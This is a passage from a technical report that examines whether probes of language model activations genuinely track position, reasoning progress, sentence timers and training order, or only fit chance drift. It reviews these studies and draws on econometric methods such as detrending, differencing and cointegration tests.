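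A nonlinear probe can convert 1/*t* into *t*. It may therefore recover position accurately from activations that would give a linear probe almost nothing. The last two points are again original calculations for an idealised layer, and a trained model can build better signals. Zuo and colleagues and the study in the next section both use nonlinear probes, so their results do not show that position is linearly decodable.

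### Beyond the training length

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* compares models with 345 million parameters, all trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The three models in the table below use the same attention design, which selects blocks of earlier text to attend to, but they differ in how they encode position. NoPE has no position encoding, T5 adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the tokens, and HoPE keeps only the faster rotations of RoPE.

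The second column gives the position probes' published score, averaged over layers, and the third gives the average error calculated from that score. The last three columns give the models' accuracy at finding one fact hidden in a text of the stated length.

| Encoding | Improvement over a constant guess | Average error, in tokens | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 512K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
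| NoPE | 47% | 1,060 | 99% | 44% | 0% |
| T5 | 37% | 1,280 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| HoPE | 15% | 1,720 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Position is easiest to decode from the model that performs worst on long texts. The same pattern appeared during training. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the probes' improvement for the NoPE model rose from 40% to 47%, while its average accuracy on three retrieval tasks with 128,000 tokens fell from 42% to 1%. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to the absolute positions it saw in training. Three models are too few to establish this, but they show that a model can be good at retrieval while its activations contain little decodable information about absolute position.

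The study also froze the probes after fitting them to the first 8,000 positions and applied them to texts of 32,000 tokens. In the middle layers of the NoPE and T5 models, the error stayed low up to about 16,000 tokens and then rose.

A readout that continues past its training range would be evidence of a real position signal, since a probe fitted to a random walk predicts a constant beyond the last date it was trained on. But the paper plots the error as a fraction of 32,768 tokens, and on that scale even a constant prediction has a small error just past the training range. A probe that never predicted more than 8,192 would have an error of 12.5% at position 12,288, 25% at position 16,384 and 75% at the end. Only errors well below these would show that the readout continues past its training range.

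A failure at longer lengths is also ambiguous, because both the probe and the model are outside their training range. The model may no longer represent position, or it may represent it in a direction that the frozen probe does not use. Fitting a new probe to the later positions would distinguish these two cases.

### Progress through a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether a linear probe can predict how far through its trace a model is. The target is each token's position divided by the final length of the trace, sorted into ten equal bins.

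They collected traces from three models on about 25,000 mathematics questions and kept about a tenth of the questions for testing. They also held out every trace longer than 16,000 tokens as a separate test set. The table gives the results for a probe on a middle layer. Guessing a bin at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct bin, traces up to 16K tokens | Correct bin, longer traces | Average error in bins, up to 16K | Average error in bins, longer traces |
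|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 31% | 13% | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 25% | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 21% | 1.09 | 2.02 |

Because the ten bins are about equally common, always choosing one of the two middle bins gives an average error of 2.5. On longer traces, the probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B therefore does worse than this constant guess. Adding the question's activations to the probes' input did not consistently help.

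A probe that reads absolute position would produce this kind of decline. No training trace is longer than 16,000 tokens, so a token at position 12,000 is always in the last quarter of its trace. In a trace of 24,000 tokens, the same position is halfway through, and the probe's estimate would be too high. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect token position and the usual trace length.

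Many other things change steadily along a trace. The model typically starts by restating the problem, accumulates intermediate results, and ends by checking and stating its answer. The answer may also become easier to decode as the model gets closer to stating it. The probes' predictions were most certain near the beginning and end of traces, where the wording is probably most formulaic. A probe that detected openings and conclusions, and gave mid-range estimates for everything else, would show the same pattern.

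Progress through a trace depends on how much the model has yet to write, which is partly undetermined. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues let a model continue several times from the same partial trace, the continuations varied in length. Even a perfect reading of the activations would therefore leave some error in predicted progress.

They also trained the models to write their own progress estimates into the trace. The best model's estimates had an average error of 16 percentage points on mathematical problems and beat estimates based on token position and typical trace length. This is better evidence that the content of a trace indicates progress, but the training added this ability. A stricter test of the original activations would hold position fixed. At token 4,000, a probe that tracks progress should distinguish a trace that will end at token 5,000 from one that will end at token 15,000.

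### Timers that reset

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, by Zhang and Marin-Llobet, uses targets that a probe cannot easily predict from drift. They built 100 documents of 48 short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright" and "Der Wald ist dunkel". The language changes every three sentences, and the topic switches between a house and a field every four. Each document starts both cycles at random points. The targets are the number of sentences since the last change of language and the number since the last change of topic. Both take the values 0, 1 and 2, because the analysis leaves out the fourth sentence of each topic block.

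Zhang and Marin-Llobet took the activation at the end of each sentence from the middle layer of each of ten models. They subtracted each document's average activation, then removed a quadratic trend in sentence number from each coordinate. They fitted the trend to all the documents together, so this step removes only the drift the documents share.

Two features of the design protect against a spurious fit. Because of the random starting points, the tenth sentence has a timer value of 0 in some documents and 1 or 2 in others, so a signal for position says nothing about the timer. The resets also prevent a probe from interpolating. Suppose that a document's activations follow a random walk in thousands of dimensions and that the researcher leaves out one sentence at a time. As in the earlier example, the probe predicts the average of the two neighbouring sentences:

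| Left-out sentence | Neighbours' values | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer at 0 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Timer at 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Timer at 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The R² is −1.25. If the target were position, the same activations would give an R² of almost exactly 1. A single drifting coordinate does no better. Over 48 sentences, its average in-sample R² is below 0.01 for the timer, compared with 0.44 for position. (These are original calculations.)

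Linear classifiers tested on new documents recovered the language timer with 84% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, and the topic timer with 40% to 53% accuracy. Guessing would give 33%. The classifiers did more than detect the sentence in which a change took place. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed those sentences and asked only whether the timer was at 1 or 2, the average accuracy was 89% for language and 60% for topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

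They then looked for the part of the activations that carries each timer. The average activations for the values 0, 1 and 2 are three points, which define a plane. They removed this plane from the activations, trained a new classifier on what was left, and tested it on further documents.

| Target | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
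| Topic timer | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for language, and removing the topic timer's plane eliminated 57% for topic. Removing the other timer's plane eliminated less than 3% in each case. The two timers are therefore largely separate in the model, although each plane contains some information about both. A general signal of how far the document has progressed would not produce this pattern.

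The selectivity was almost the same without the fixed rhythm of a regular schedule. With random gaps of three, four or five sentences, removing the other timer's plane did 3.4% as much damage as removing the timer's own. In real conversations, with timers for a common type of utterance and for expressions of emotion, the ratio was higher, at 12.6%.

Longer timers share some of the difficulty with position, because they rise for longer before they reset. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tried timers with up to 51 values. The rank correlation between true and predicted values fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, but the timers became harder to separate. Removing the directions for one timer lowered the correlation for the other by 0.15% when the timers had three values and by 4.9% when they had 51. Removing random directions lowered it by less than 1% in every case.

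None of this requires the model to count sentences. A change of language could set off a response that fades over the next few sentences, and a probe could read the time since the change from the strength of that response. (A running average of the languages in the text would not be enough for a linear probe, because it moves one way after a switch to English and the opposite way after a switch to German.) Some evidence suggests a general response to change. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared six kinds of event, including changes of language, speaker label and punctuation, and found that a single plane recovered 78.5% of the signal in the six separate planes. A fading response would still be a genuine measure of elapsed time, unlike a chance fit to drift.

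### Changing the decoded timer

Zhang and Marin-Llobet also tested whether the models use these planes. They first checked that the schedule affects the models' predictions. At the same timer value, a model should assign a higher probability to a switch if earlier switches came every three sentences rather than every four, because the next one is due sooner. They compared the probabilities of the same next sentence in English and German and found this effect in all ten models. It ranged from 1.8 to 4.1 in log odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

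They then added a vector to the activation that moved it from the average for timer value 1 to the average for value 2. Over all pairs of values, a probe decoded the intended value after such a shift in 94% of cases, compared with 7% after a random shift of the same length. A shift half as long changed the decoded timer in 48% of cases and left the other timer's decoded value unchanged in 93%.

The models' predictions hardly changed. The shift from 1 to 2 changed the log odds by 0.005 on average and by at most 0.025 in any model. It had a larger effect than an equally long shift of the topic timer in only five of the ten models, as expected by chance.

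The models may not use the plane, even though they clearly respond to the schedule. Or they may use the information at other layers, or attend directly to earlier sentences, which the shift did not alter. In either case, the 94% describes only the probe, because moving an activation to a point that the probe decodes as 2 will make the probe output 2, whether or not the model uses any information there.

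### Six stages of training

Training order differs from the other targets because nothing in the text indicates it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made sure of this by replacing the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, so the model could not recognise anyone from its original training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each. They then asked about every string in a form the model had not seen in training, such as what the string means, and recorded the activations.

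The average activation for each group gives six points, or centroids. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew a line from the first group's centroid towards the last, averaged over several prompts and two training runs. The centroids' positions along this line follow the order of training. They also lie on an almost straight line in a plot that adds a second axis.

That plot alone is weak evidence. If the six centroids were successive points of a random walk in thousands of dimensions, they would be in perfect order and evenly spaced along the line from first to last. Their first two principal components would account for 64% and 17% of the variance between them, as calculated for this report. The measured shares are 72% and 10%, and the real centroids also lie on a slight curve in that plot.

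Repeated runs provide much better evidence. The line came from two runs, but it also put the centroids of two others in the right order, even though those runs used different strings for the names. Six unrelated points would fall in the right order 1 time in 720, and would do so in both runs about 1 time in 500,000. A line based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order, whereas in a random walk it would leave the first five at about the same point. All the runs began from the same pre-trained model, which may explain why they agree on the direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect the direction existed before fine-tuning.

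This rules out chance drift, but the six points could be in the right order because of a record of time or because of any other quantity that rises or falls steadily with time. The obvious candidate is the strength of the model's memory, since each new stage can partly overwrite the last. If every stage halved what remained of earlier ones, the six groups would have strengths of 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which are in the right order and have the widest gaps between the most recent groups. The measured centroids are also further apart at the recent end, although the stages were equally long.

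Several of the experiments bear on this:

- When the model trained on one group again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the recent end. The direction therefore does not record when the model first saw something. Other groups sometimes changed order too, although the time since their own training was no different relative to each other.
- Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end.
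- A line from groups the model had never seen to groups it had seen also ordered the groups by recency.
- The centroids kept their original order through the 30 passes of mixed training, although the model had by then seen all six groups equally recently.

The first three results fit a measure of familiarity at least as well as they fit a timestamp. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the last result is hard to explain with a simple measure of recency, and they leave its explanation open.

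They tested whether differences in confidence or in the activations' general properties could explain the probes' success. In a model trained in two stages, they selected the probe's training examples so that the two groups matched on six statistics of the activations, such as length and largest value, and separately on seven statistics of the model's next-token predictions. Compared with discarding the same number of examples at random, this matching noticeably lowered accuracy at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Matching on the variety and confidence of longer continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but the probes remained well above chance.

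These checks rule out the simplest versions of the explanation but not memory strength, because a model's confidence about what a string means is not the same as how well it has memorized the birthplace of the person the string names.

Other controls show that training order produces the signal. Probe accuracy was only 50% when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it was not fine-tuned, or when the probe's labels were random. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models. It does not depend on repetition, because it appeared even in stages with a single pass through the data.

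The signal seems to be tied to people rather than to individual facts. In another experiment, the model saw every person in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and after mixed training they could not identify it at all.

After fine-tuning to report which of two training stages a string came from, the model was right for 80% of held-out strings. This shows that the model's own computation can use the information, but not that it did so before fine-tuning.

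Varying the amount of training would better separate time from memory. If the model made 30 passes through an early group and three through a later one, a probe that read a timestamp would still put the groups in order, while one that read memory strength might reverse them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in training would reverse the order.

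## Detrending and differencing

When two drifting series fit each other suspiciously well, economists usually remove the drift and fit them again. They either subtract a fitted trend or replace each value with its change since the previous one. Both methods can work well for studying how two series relate, but neither works directly on a probe whose target is time.

### Two ways to remove drift

Detrending fits a function of time to a series and keeps the residuals. With a straight line, the detrended series is

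$$\tilde y_t = y_t - \hat b_0 - \hat b_1 t$$

Differencing keeps the changes:

$$\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Series A and B from the earlier five-point example had an R² of 0.82 only because both slope upwards. Detrending leaves only their noise, and R² falls to exactly zero. Differencing gives changes of 0, 3, 1 and 4 for A and 6, 1, 1 and 6 for B, which are also uncorrelated.

The choice between the two methods depends on the series. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the usual rule, which is to subtract a fitted trend if the series fluctuates around one, and to difference the series if shocks accumulate in it, as in a random walk. Each change in a random walk is the latest shock, so differencing leaves independent values.

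Differencing a straight line with independent noise gives

$$\Delta y_t = b_1 + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Differencing removes the trend, but every shock then appears twice, with opposite signs. The noise variance doubles, and adjacent values have a correlation of −0.5. *Do Stationarity Transformations Actually Improve Time Series Forecasts?* (2026) measured −0.43 in one such series. In its experiments, detrending and differencing removed trends about equally well, but detrending lowered forecast errors and differencing raised them.

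Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that detrending a random walk leaves residuals that appear to follow a cycle, with a period of about 0.83 of the sample length. Detrending removes most of the walk's slowest wave, which looks much like a straight line. The next wave is a full cycle, which a line cannot fit at all, so its share of the expected variance rises from 15% to 38%.

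Two detrended walks therefore still consist mostly of slow waves, and *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that they still correlate spuriously. For long, independent walks, detrending lowers the average R² only from 0.24 to about 0.14. (This figure and the 38% are original calculations.)

### Adding the trend to the regression

In the early twentieth century, economists disagreed about whether to detrend each series before a regression or to add time as another regressor. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that the two methods give the same coefficients, and Michael Lovell extended the proof in 1963 to any set of control variables. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) writes the full regression as

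$$Y = Z\beta + w\alpha + \varepsilon$$

where *Z* holds the regressors of interest and *w* the controls. For a linear trend, *w* is a column of ones and a column of times. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem states that

$$\hat\beta = (Z^{\top}MZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}MY, \qquad M = I - w(w^{\top}w)^{-1}w^{\top}$$

Multiplying a series by *M* gives its residuals from a regression on *w*. Regressing the detrended *Y* on the detrended *Z* therefore gives the same $\hat\beta$ as the full regression. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that detrending only the regressors also gives the same $\hat\beta$.

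Probes usually have a ridge penalty, which the original theorem does not cover. Yamada (2017), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for the lasso and the ridge regression*, showed that it still holds as long as the penalty does not apply to the controls. So adding an unpenalised trend to a probe is the same as fitting the probe to detrended activations.

As *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) emphasises, the theorem is pure linear algebra and requires no assumptions about how the data were generated. It guarantees that the two procedures agree, but not that a straight line was the right trend to remove.

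### When a trend term is enough

Wu and colleagues tested how well adding a trend term prevents spurious regressions. The table shows how often they found a statistically significant relationship between two independent series, each with 100 values and a slope of 0.2 per step. With a sound test, they would find one 5% of the time.

| Regression | Independent noise | Strongly autocorrelated noise (φ = 0.9) |
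|---|---|---|
| Without a trend term | 100% | 100% |
| With a trend term | 5% | over 40% |
| With a trend term and FGLS | not needed | about 6% |

Feasible generalised least squares (FGLS) estimates the correlation $\hat\rho$ between adjacent residuals, then regresses $y_t - \hat\rho y_{t-1}$ on $x_t - \hat\rho x_{t-1}$ and the trend. The amount of differencing therefore depends on the data. If $\hat\rho$ is 0, FGLS is the ordinary regression with a trend term, and if $\hat\rho$ is 1, it is a regression on differences.

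Adding only a trend term also fails when the dependent variable is a random walk and the regressor is a trending series with strongly autocorrelated noise. The false positive rate then rises from 46% for series of length 50 to 64% for length 10,000, while FGLS keeps it between 5% and 6%. Wu and colleagues did not simulate two random walks.

If the slope of the dependent series suddenly changes, the regression also needs a term for that break. Wu and colleagues assume that the researcher knows when the breaks occur. Researchers seldom know this for activations, and a researcher who can add breaks freely can remove almost any pattern.

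They also applied the method to Yule's data on Church of England marriages and mortality:

| Regression | Weight on marriages | t statistic | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trend term | 0.419 | 20.5 | 0.903 |
| With a trend term | 0.122 | 4.4 | 0.976 |
| With a trend term and FGLS | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

The estimate $\hat\rho$ is 0.95, so the last regression is close to a regression on yearly changes. R² rises even though the relationship between marriages and mortality disappears, because the trend and the previous year's error predict mortality very well without marriages.

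A real relationship can remain detectable after a trend term is added to the regression. When Wu and colleagues simulated a series that depended on a trending regressor, the regressor stayed clearly significant after they added the trend, because it also fluctuated around its trend and the dependent series followed those fluctuations.

### Kind words in Congress

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that a decline in prosocial language, such as words about helping others, partly explained the US public's disapproval of Congress. The monthly levels of the two series had a correlation of 0.55 (p < 0.001). Koplenig (2015) reanalysed the data in *Autocorrelated errors explain the apparent relationship between disapproval of the US Congress*.

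Koplenig first plotted each month's residual against the previous month's and found strong autocorrelation, which invalidates the p-value. A test for unit roots could not rule out that either series drifts like a random walk (p = 0.87 for disapproval and 0.34 for language). Koplenig therefore regressed the monthly changes on each other:

$$\Delta y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

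The correlation fell to −0.07, with a p-value of 0.27. The original correlation is thus poor evidence that language affects disapproval.

Language may still have an effect. If voters respond over several years to a gradual change in tone, monthly changes contain very little of that response and a lot of noise from the word counts. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) raises the same concern about financial data, where differencing can discard slow movements that help with prediction. It discusses a compromise called fractional differencing, which subtracts a weighted sum of many past values and so keeps some of the slow movement.

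### Time has no residual

Suppose that a probe's target is a token's position and a researcher detrends the data to rule out a spurious fit. The target is itself a straight line, so its residuals from a linear trend are all zero. With *A* as the table of activations, the probe's weights are

$$\hat W = (A^{\top}MA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}MY = 0$$

because *MY* = 0. Detrending only the activations gives the same result, since the theorem does not require any change to *Y*. Differencing fails too, because position always changes by exactly 1 and a constant leaves nothing to predict.

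After detrending, the probe's weights are zero whether or not the model represents position, so the probe's failure is not evidence against a timeline. Economists can remove time because they are studying something else, such as mortality, that still varies once the trend is gone. A researcher probing for time must instead remove a suspected rival explanation, such as period vocabulary, or choose a different target.

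These substitutes usually discard much of the variation in dates. If a share *s* of the variance remains, the square of the earlier formula for correlations within centuries gives the R² that a genuine but noisy timeline would have for that part:

$$R^2_{\text{left}} = \frac{s}{s + (1-R^2)/R^2}$$

Here R² is the probe's score before the removal. If R² is 0.8, the score after the removal is 0.67 when half the variance remains and 0.17 when 5% remains. A low score after a removal is therefore hard to interpret without this calculation.

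### Narrow windows, matched pairs and resets

One substitute is to test whether a probe can order people within a century, which removes all differences between centuries. For historical figures, this leaves only 0.4% of the variance. Within decades, the expected correlation for Llama-2-7B would be about 0.012, and distinguishing it from zero at two standard errors would require roughly 28,000 names.

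Songs, films and books are more promising. If their release dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, the 70B model's R² of 0.885 implies a correlation of about 0.47 within decades, which would be easy to detect. But styles and vocabulary also change within a decade, so finding this correlation would rule out only rival explanations in which the model distinguishes nothing finer than whole decades, such as a set of decade labels.

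Another option is to match people by occupation, country and fame, and predict the difference between their years of death from the difference between their activations:

$$y_i - y_j = (x_i - x_j)^{\top}W + \text{error}$$

Subtracting one French physicist's activation from another's removes any vector that being a French physicist adds equally to both. This is a suggestion based on how economists compare matched units, not a published probing method. The subtraction does not remove the differences between a physicist of 1700 and one of 1900, including the vocabulary around their names.

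Each difference contains the noise of two activations, so pairs need to be far apart in time. For example, if a coordinate tracks position over 8,000 tokens with an R² of 0.8 and independent noise, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,155 tokens. The difference between neighbouring tokens has a signal of 1 token and noise of about 1,630 tokens. For tokens 4,000 apart, the signal is more than twice the noise.

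Pairs can also expose drift if the training and test pairs come from separate stretches of time. The steps of a high-dimensional random walk are nearly perpendicular, so a probe trained on pairs from the first half would predict differences near zero in the second half. A probe that had found a lasting direction for time would still work there. If the stretches overlap, the pairs share steps, and a probe can pass the test on drift alone.

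Finally, a researcher can choose a target that resets, like the sentence timers that Zhang and Marin-Llobet used, which count the sentences since a change of language. Such a target hardly correlates with position over a long text, so removing a trend in position leaves it almost intact. But position and dates are different quantities, and a successful probe for a timer does not establish that the model represents them. A target that resets can also have confounds that reset with it. For example, seasonal words return every year along with the month.

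### Removing a named rival

A more direct approach is to replace time in the controls *w* with measures of the rival explanation, such as vocabulary. *M* then removes only the part of the date that those measures predict.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) discusses two methods of this kind. Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a baseline that already contains the correlated feature. The paper's own "encoding probe" works in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from several properties at once and estimating how much each contributes. Time can be one of these properties, and its contribution disappears only if the others predict it completely. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information.

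In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested how well such removal works for concepts with two values, such as whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse. The nuisance was the person's gender, which matched the usual stereotype in 90% of the training examples. Many probes were equally accurate, but editing only the gender in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe.

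Removing the directions associated with gender before fitting a probe reduced the shift from 22% to 7%, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Training on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated mostly eliminated the shift. For dates, such data would need texts whose vocabulary does not match their period, such as modern historical novels. For historical figures, dates cannot be fully separated from what people are known for, because some activities, such as appearing on television, were impossible in earlier centuries.

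Removing a confound from the activations can also remove part of a real timeline. When Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2-7B's activations what word vectors could predict, R² fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. A real but noisy timeline would produce about the same drop, so the result doesn't show that the probe relied mostly on vocabulary. GloVe vectors alone account for half the variance in dates. By the formula above, such a timeline would have an R² of 0.64 for the other half. Barenholtz's probe still had to predict the whole date, so the expected score is half of that, or 0.32, assuming the timeline's errors are unrelated to vocabulary.

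The removal can also be incomplete. Word vectors are an imperfect measure of period vocabulary, and a probe can still use whatever they miss.

### Reporting the rivals first

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets out a protocol that would suit date probes, although its own purpose is to test whether a model's activations distinguish benchmark questions that were in its training data from questions that were not. The two sets often come from different periods, so a probe can separate them by topic and style.

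Braun requires researchers to declare a set of nuisance features and report how well these separate the two sets before reporting anything about the probe. The features include averaged token vectors, short letter sequences, text length, and statistics from another language model that has not seen the questions. On WikiMIA, a data set split by date, these features reached 86% balanced accuracy without any processing by the model under study, so Braun draws no conclusion from the probe's success there. On better-matched sets from the Pile, the features did no better than chance, at 49% to 52%.

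Subtracting this baseline's accuracy from the probe's is unreliable. In simulations with no real effect, the largest difference at any layer appeared significant 3% of the time with 96 control features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With more features, the baseline classifier estimated its weights less precisely and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better. Comparing the R² of word vectors with that of activations carries a similar risk if the numbers of features differ.

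Braun instead examines how accuracy changes from layer to layer and compares this with a placebo, the same analysis applied to two halves of the unseen questions. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, one of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the placebo varied more across random splits of the unseen questions than the test statistic did under the null hypothesis. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reported no detection.

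A similar report on a date probe would list period vocabulary, occupation, fame and the language of each name as nuisance features, and give the held-out R² from these features alone. It would then give the improvement from the activations, with an uncertainty that accounts for both scores. Braun recommends publishing the list so that others can add to it, because a probe that outperforms every listed feature may still be using an unlisted one.

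## Unit-root and cointegration tests

Detrending and differencing remove drift before the regression. A cointegration test leaves the drift in, fits one series to another, and checks whether the errors still drift. The test suits a probe for a quantity that wanders, such as an interest rate, much better than a probe for a date or a position.

### Testing a single series

The procedure begins with a test of each series on its own. The next change in a random walk does not depend on its current level, whereas a stationary series tends to fall when it is above its mean and rise when it is below. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test estimates the strength of this pull:

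$$\Delta y_t = a + \gamma\, y_{t-1} + c_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \dots + c_k \Delta y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

For a random walk, γ is zero. If each value is 0.9 times the last plus a shock, γ is −0.1. The earlier changes on the right-hand side account for short-lived autocorrelation. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error, and a large negative value is evidence against a unit root.

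The usual one-sided 5% threshold of −1.64 is too lenient, because under the null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) the regressor is a random walk. MacKinnon estimated the correct thresholds by simulation in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (1990) and refined them in a 2010 reissue. For a long series, the 5% threshold is −2.86, or −3.41 if the regression includes a linear trend.

Failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that there is one. By a rough calculation, when φ = 0.99 the test needs more than 1,000 values to detect stationarity even half the time. Many researchers therefore also run the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is stationarity. It is based on the running total of the series' deviations from its mean or trend. In a stationary series the deviations largely cancel, while in a random walk the total becomes very large. If neither test rejects its null hypothesis,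 the data are insufficient to tell whether the series has a unit root. If both tests reject, the series may have a sudden break or a curved trend, which neither test allows for.

### Testing several series together

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, call a series integrated of order one if it has no deterministic component and becomes stationary after being differenced once. Two such series are cointegrated if some weighted combination is stationary. For example, if *x* is a random walk and *y* is 2*x* plus independent noise, neither series is stationary, but *y* − 2*x* is just the noise.

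To test for cointegration, a researcher first checks that both series have a unit root, then regresses one on the other and applies the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test to the residuals. Under the null hypothesis, the series are not cointegrated and the residuals also have a unit root.

A unit-root test on the residuals requires a stricter threshold than one on an ordinary series, because least squares makes the residuals as small as possible, which removes some of their drift even if the series are unrelated. Phillips and Ouliaris (1990) worked out the theory for long series in *Asymptotic Properties of Residual Based Tests for Cointegration*. The thresholds below are MacKinnon's, and they become stricter with every series added.

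| Number of series, including the target | 5% threshold | 5% threshold with a trend in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary unit-root test) | −2.86 | −3.41 |
| 2 | −3.34 | −3.78 |
| 3 | −3.74 | −4.12 |
| 7 | −4.98 | −5.23 |
| 12 | −6.11 | −6.31 |

MacKinnon points out that the statistic changes if *x* and *y* swap places, so it can be worth running the test both ways. The thresholds for a regression without a trend assume that the series gain no constant amount per step. If the series do gain one, these thresholds can be quite misleading, and the regression should include a trend.

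Søren Johansen's test avoids the choice of a dependent series. It models the changes in all *N* series at once:

$$\Delta x_t = \Pi\, x_{t-1} + \text{earlier changes} + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of all the series at time *t*, and Π is a matrix of weights. The rank of Π is the number of independent combinations of the levels that help predict the next changes, and it equals the number of cointegrating relationships. A rank of zero means there are none, and a rank of *N* means that every series is stationary. The test starts with the hypothesis that the rank is zero and raises the hypothesized rank by one after each rejection, stopping at the first rank it fails to reject.

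### What a stationary residual means

When two cointegrated series drift apart, at least one of them moves to close the gap. Engle and Granger call this error correction. If the series close a fifth of the gap each month, a gap of 10 shrinks to 8 after one month and 6.4 after two. In Engle and Granger's data, consumption and income were cointegrated, as were short-term and long-term interest rates, but wages and prices were not.

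Cointegration also justifies a regression on the levels. Stock (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Least Squares Estimators of Cointegrating Vectors*, showed that the typical error in the estimated weights is nearly inversely proportional to the length of the series, rather than to its square root. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the error almost tenfold, instead of about threefold.

Cointegration is evidence against chance drift, but it does not show that one series affects the other, because both may follow a shared trend. Suppose that *w* is a random walk, *x* is *w* plus noise, and *y* is 2*w* plus different noise. Then *x* and *y* are cointegrated because *y* − 2*x* is stationary, although neither influences the other. For a probe, *w* could be a gradual change in vocabulary that affects both the activations and the target.

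The result is also uninformative if the series have no unit root. Any combination of stationary series is stationary, whether or not they are related. Unrelated series with linear trends do not meet Engle and Granger's definition either, but they would pass a residual test without a trend term because their trends cancel in the regression.

### Life expectancy and Icelandic births

Several economists have argued that national income and life expectancy are cointegrated and therefore causally linked. *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (Tapia Granados and Ionides, 2025) largely reproduced two of these results. Johansen's test rejected the null hypothesis of no cointegration for England and Wales from 1920 to 1999 (p < 0.0001).

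They then tested series that could not plausibly have such a link. Italian life expectancy was also "cointegrated" with births in Iceland, Brazil's money supply, and Amazon's share price, for which they relabelled daily prices from 1997 and 1998 as annual data starting in 1860. When they generated random walks with a constant drift, they found cointegration with life expectancy or mortality in a large majority of trials.

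Tapia Granados and Ionides trace the problem to the unit-root tests. These tests compare a random walk with fluctuations around a constant or a simple trend, so they cannot identify a curved deterministic trend. A researcher who assumes that every trend is a random walk may mistake the similarity between two curves for a long-run equilibrium. A smooth trend can take only a limited number of shapes over a century, so similar curves are easy to find.

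The paper shows that absurd examples are easy to find, but not how often a properly specified test fails, because its authors searched through many series. The sample code in the appendix also fits Johansen's model without an intercept, so the model has no term for a constant drift, which may explain some of the results for random walks with drift. The authors consider the problem more fundamental than misuse of the tests, and cite earlier work in which Johansen's test found spurious cointegration under common conditions.

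A cointegration test can miss a relationship between the short-run changes in two series. Tapia Granados found that life expectancy in England and Wales rose faster in years when the economy grew more slowly, although both series rose over the long run. A test of the levels depends mostly on that one long rise, while the yearly changes provide many more comparisons.

### The residuals of a probe

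For a probe, the residuals are the prediction errors in time order. The econometric sources do not cover probes for dates and positions, so the rest of this discussion of them is original to this report.

If the target is a token's position, the procedure fails at the first step. Position always rises by exactly 1, so the ADF regression fits perfectly with *a* = 1 and γ = 0. The standard error is also zero, so the test statistic is 0/0. Monthly and yearly targets have the same problem. Engle and Granger's definition excludes deterministic components such as a straight line.

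A researcher can instead regress a coordinate of the activations on position and test the residuals for a unit root. If the coordinate was chosen without using the text under test, this amounts to an ordinary ADF test with a trend, with a threshold of −3.41. A rejection would mean that the coordinate's departures from a line do not accumulate. This is also true of a short-memory coordinate with no trend, so the evidence for position has to come from the slope. The unit-root test only helps to choose a suitable standard error for the slope.

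Data sets of historical figures raise a different difficulty. Many people died in the same year, and nothing determines their order within it. Suppose one sorts Barenholtz's 7,316 test figures by year of death and applies the simplest Dickey-Fuller test, without earlier changes, to the probe's errors. If the errors come from a noisy timeline, the statistic is about

$$-\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2-R^2}}$$

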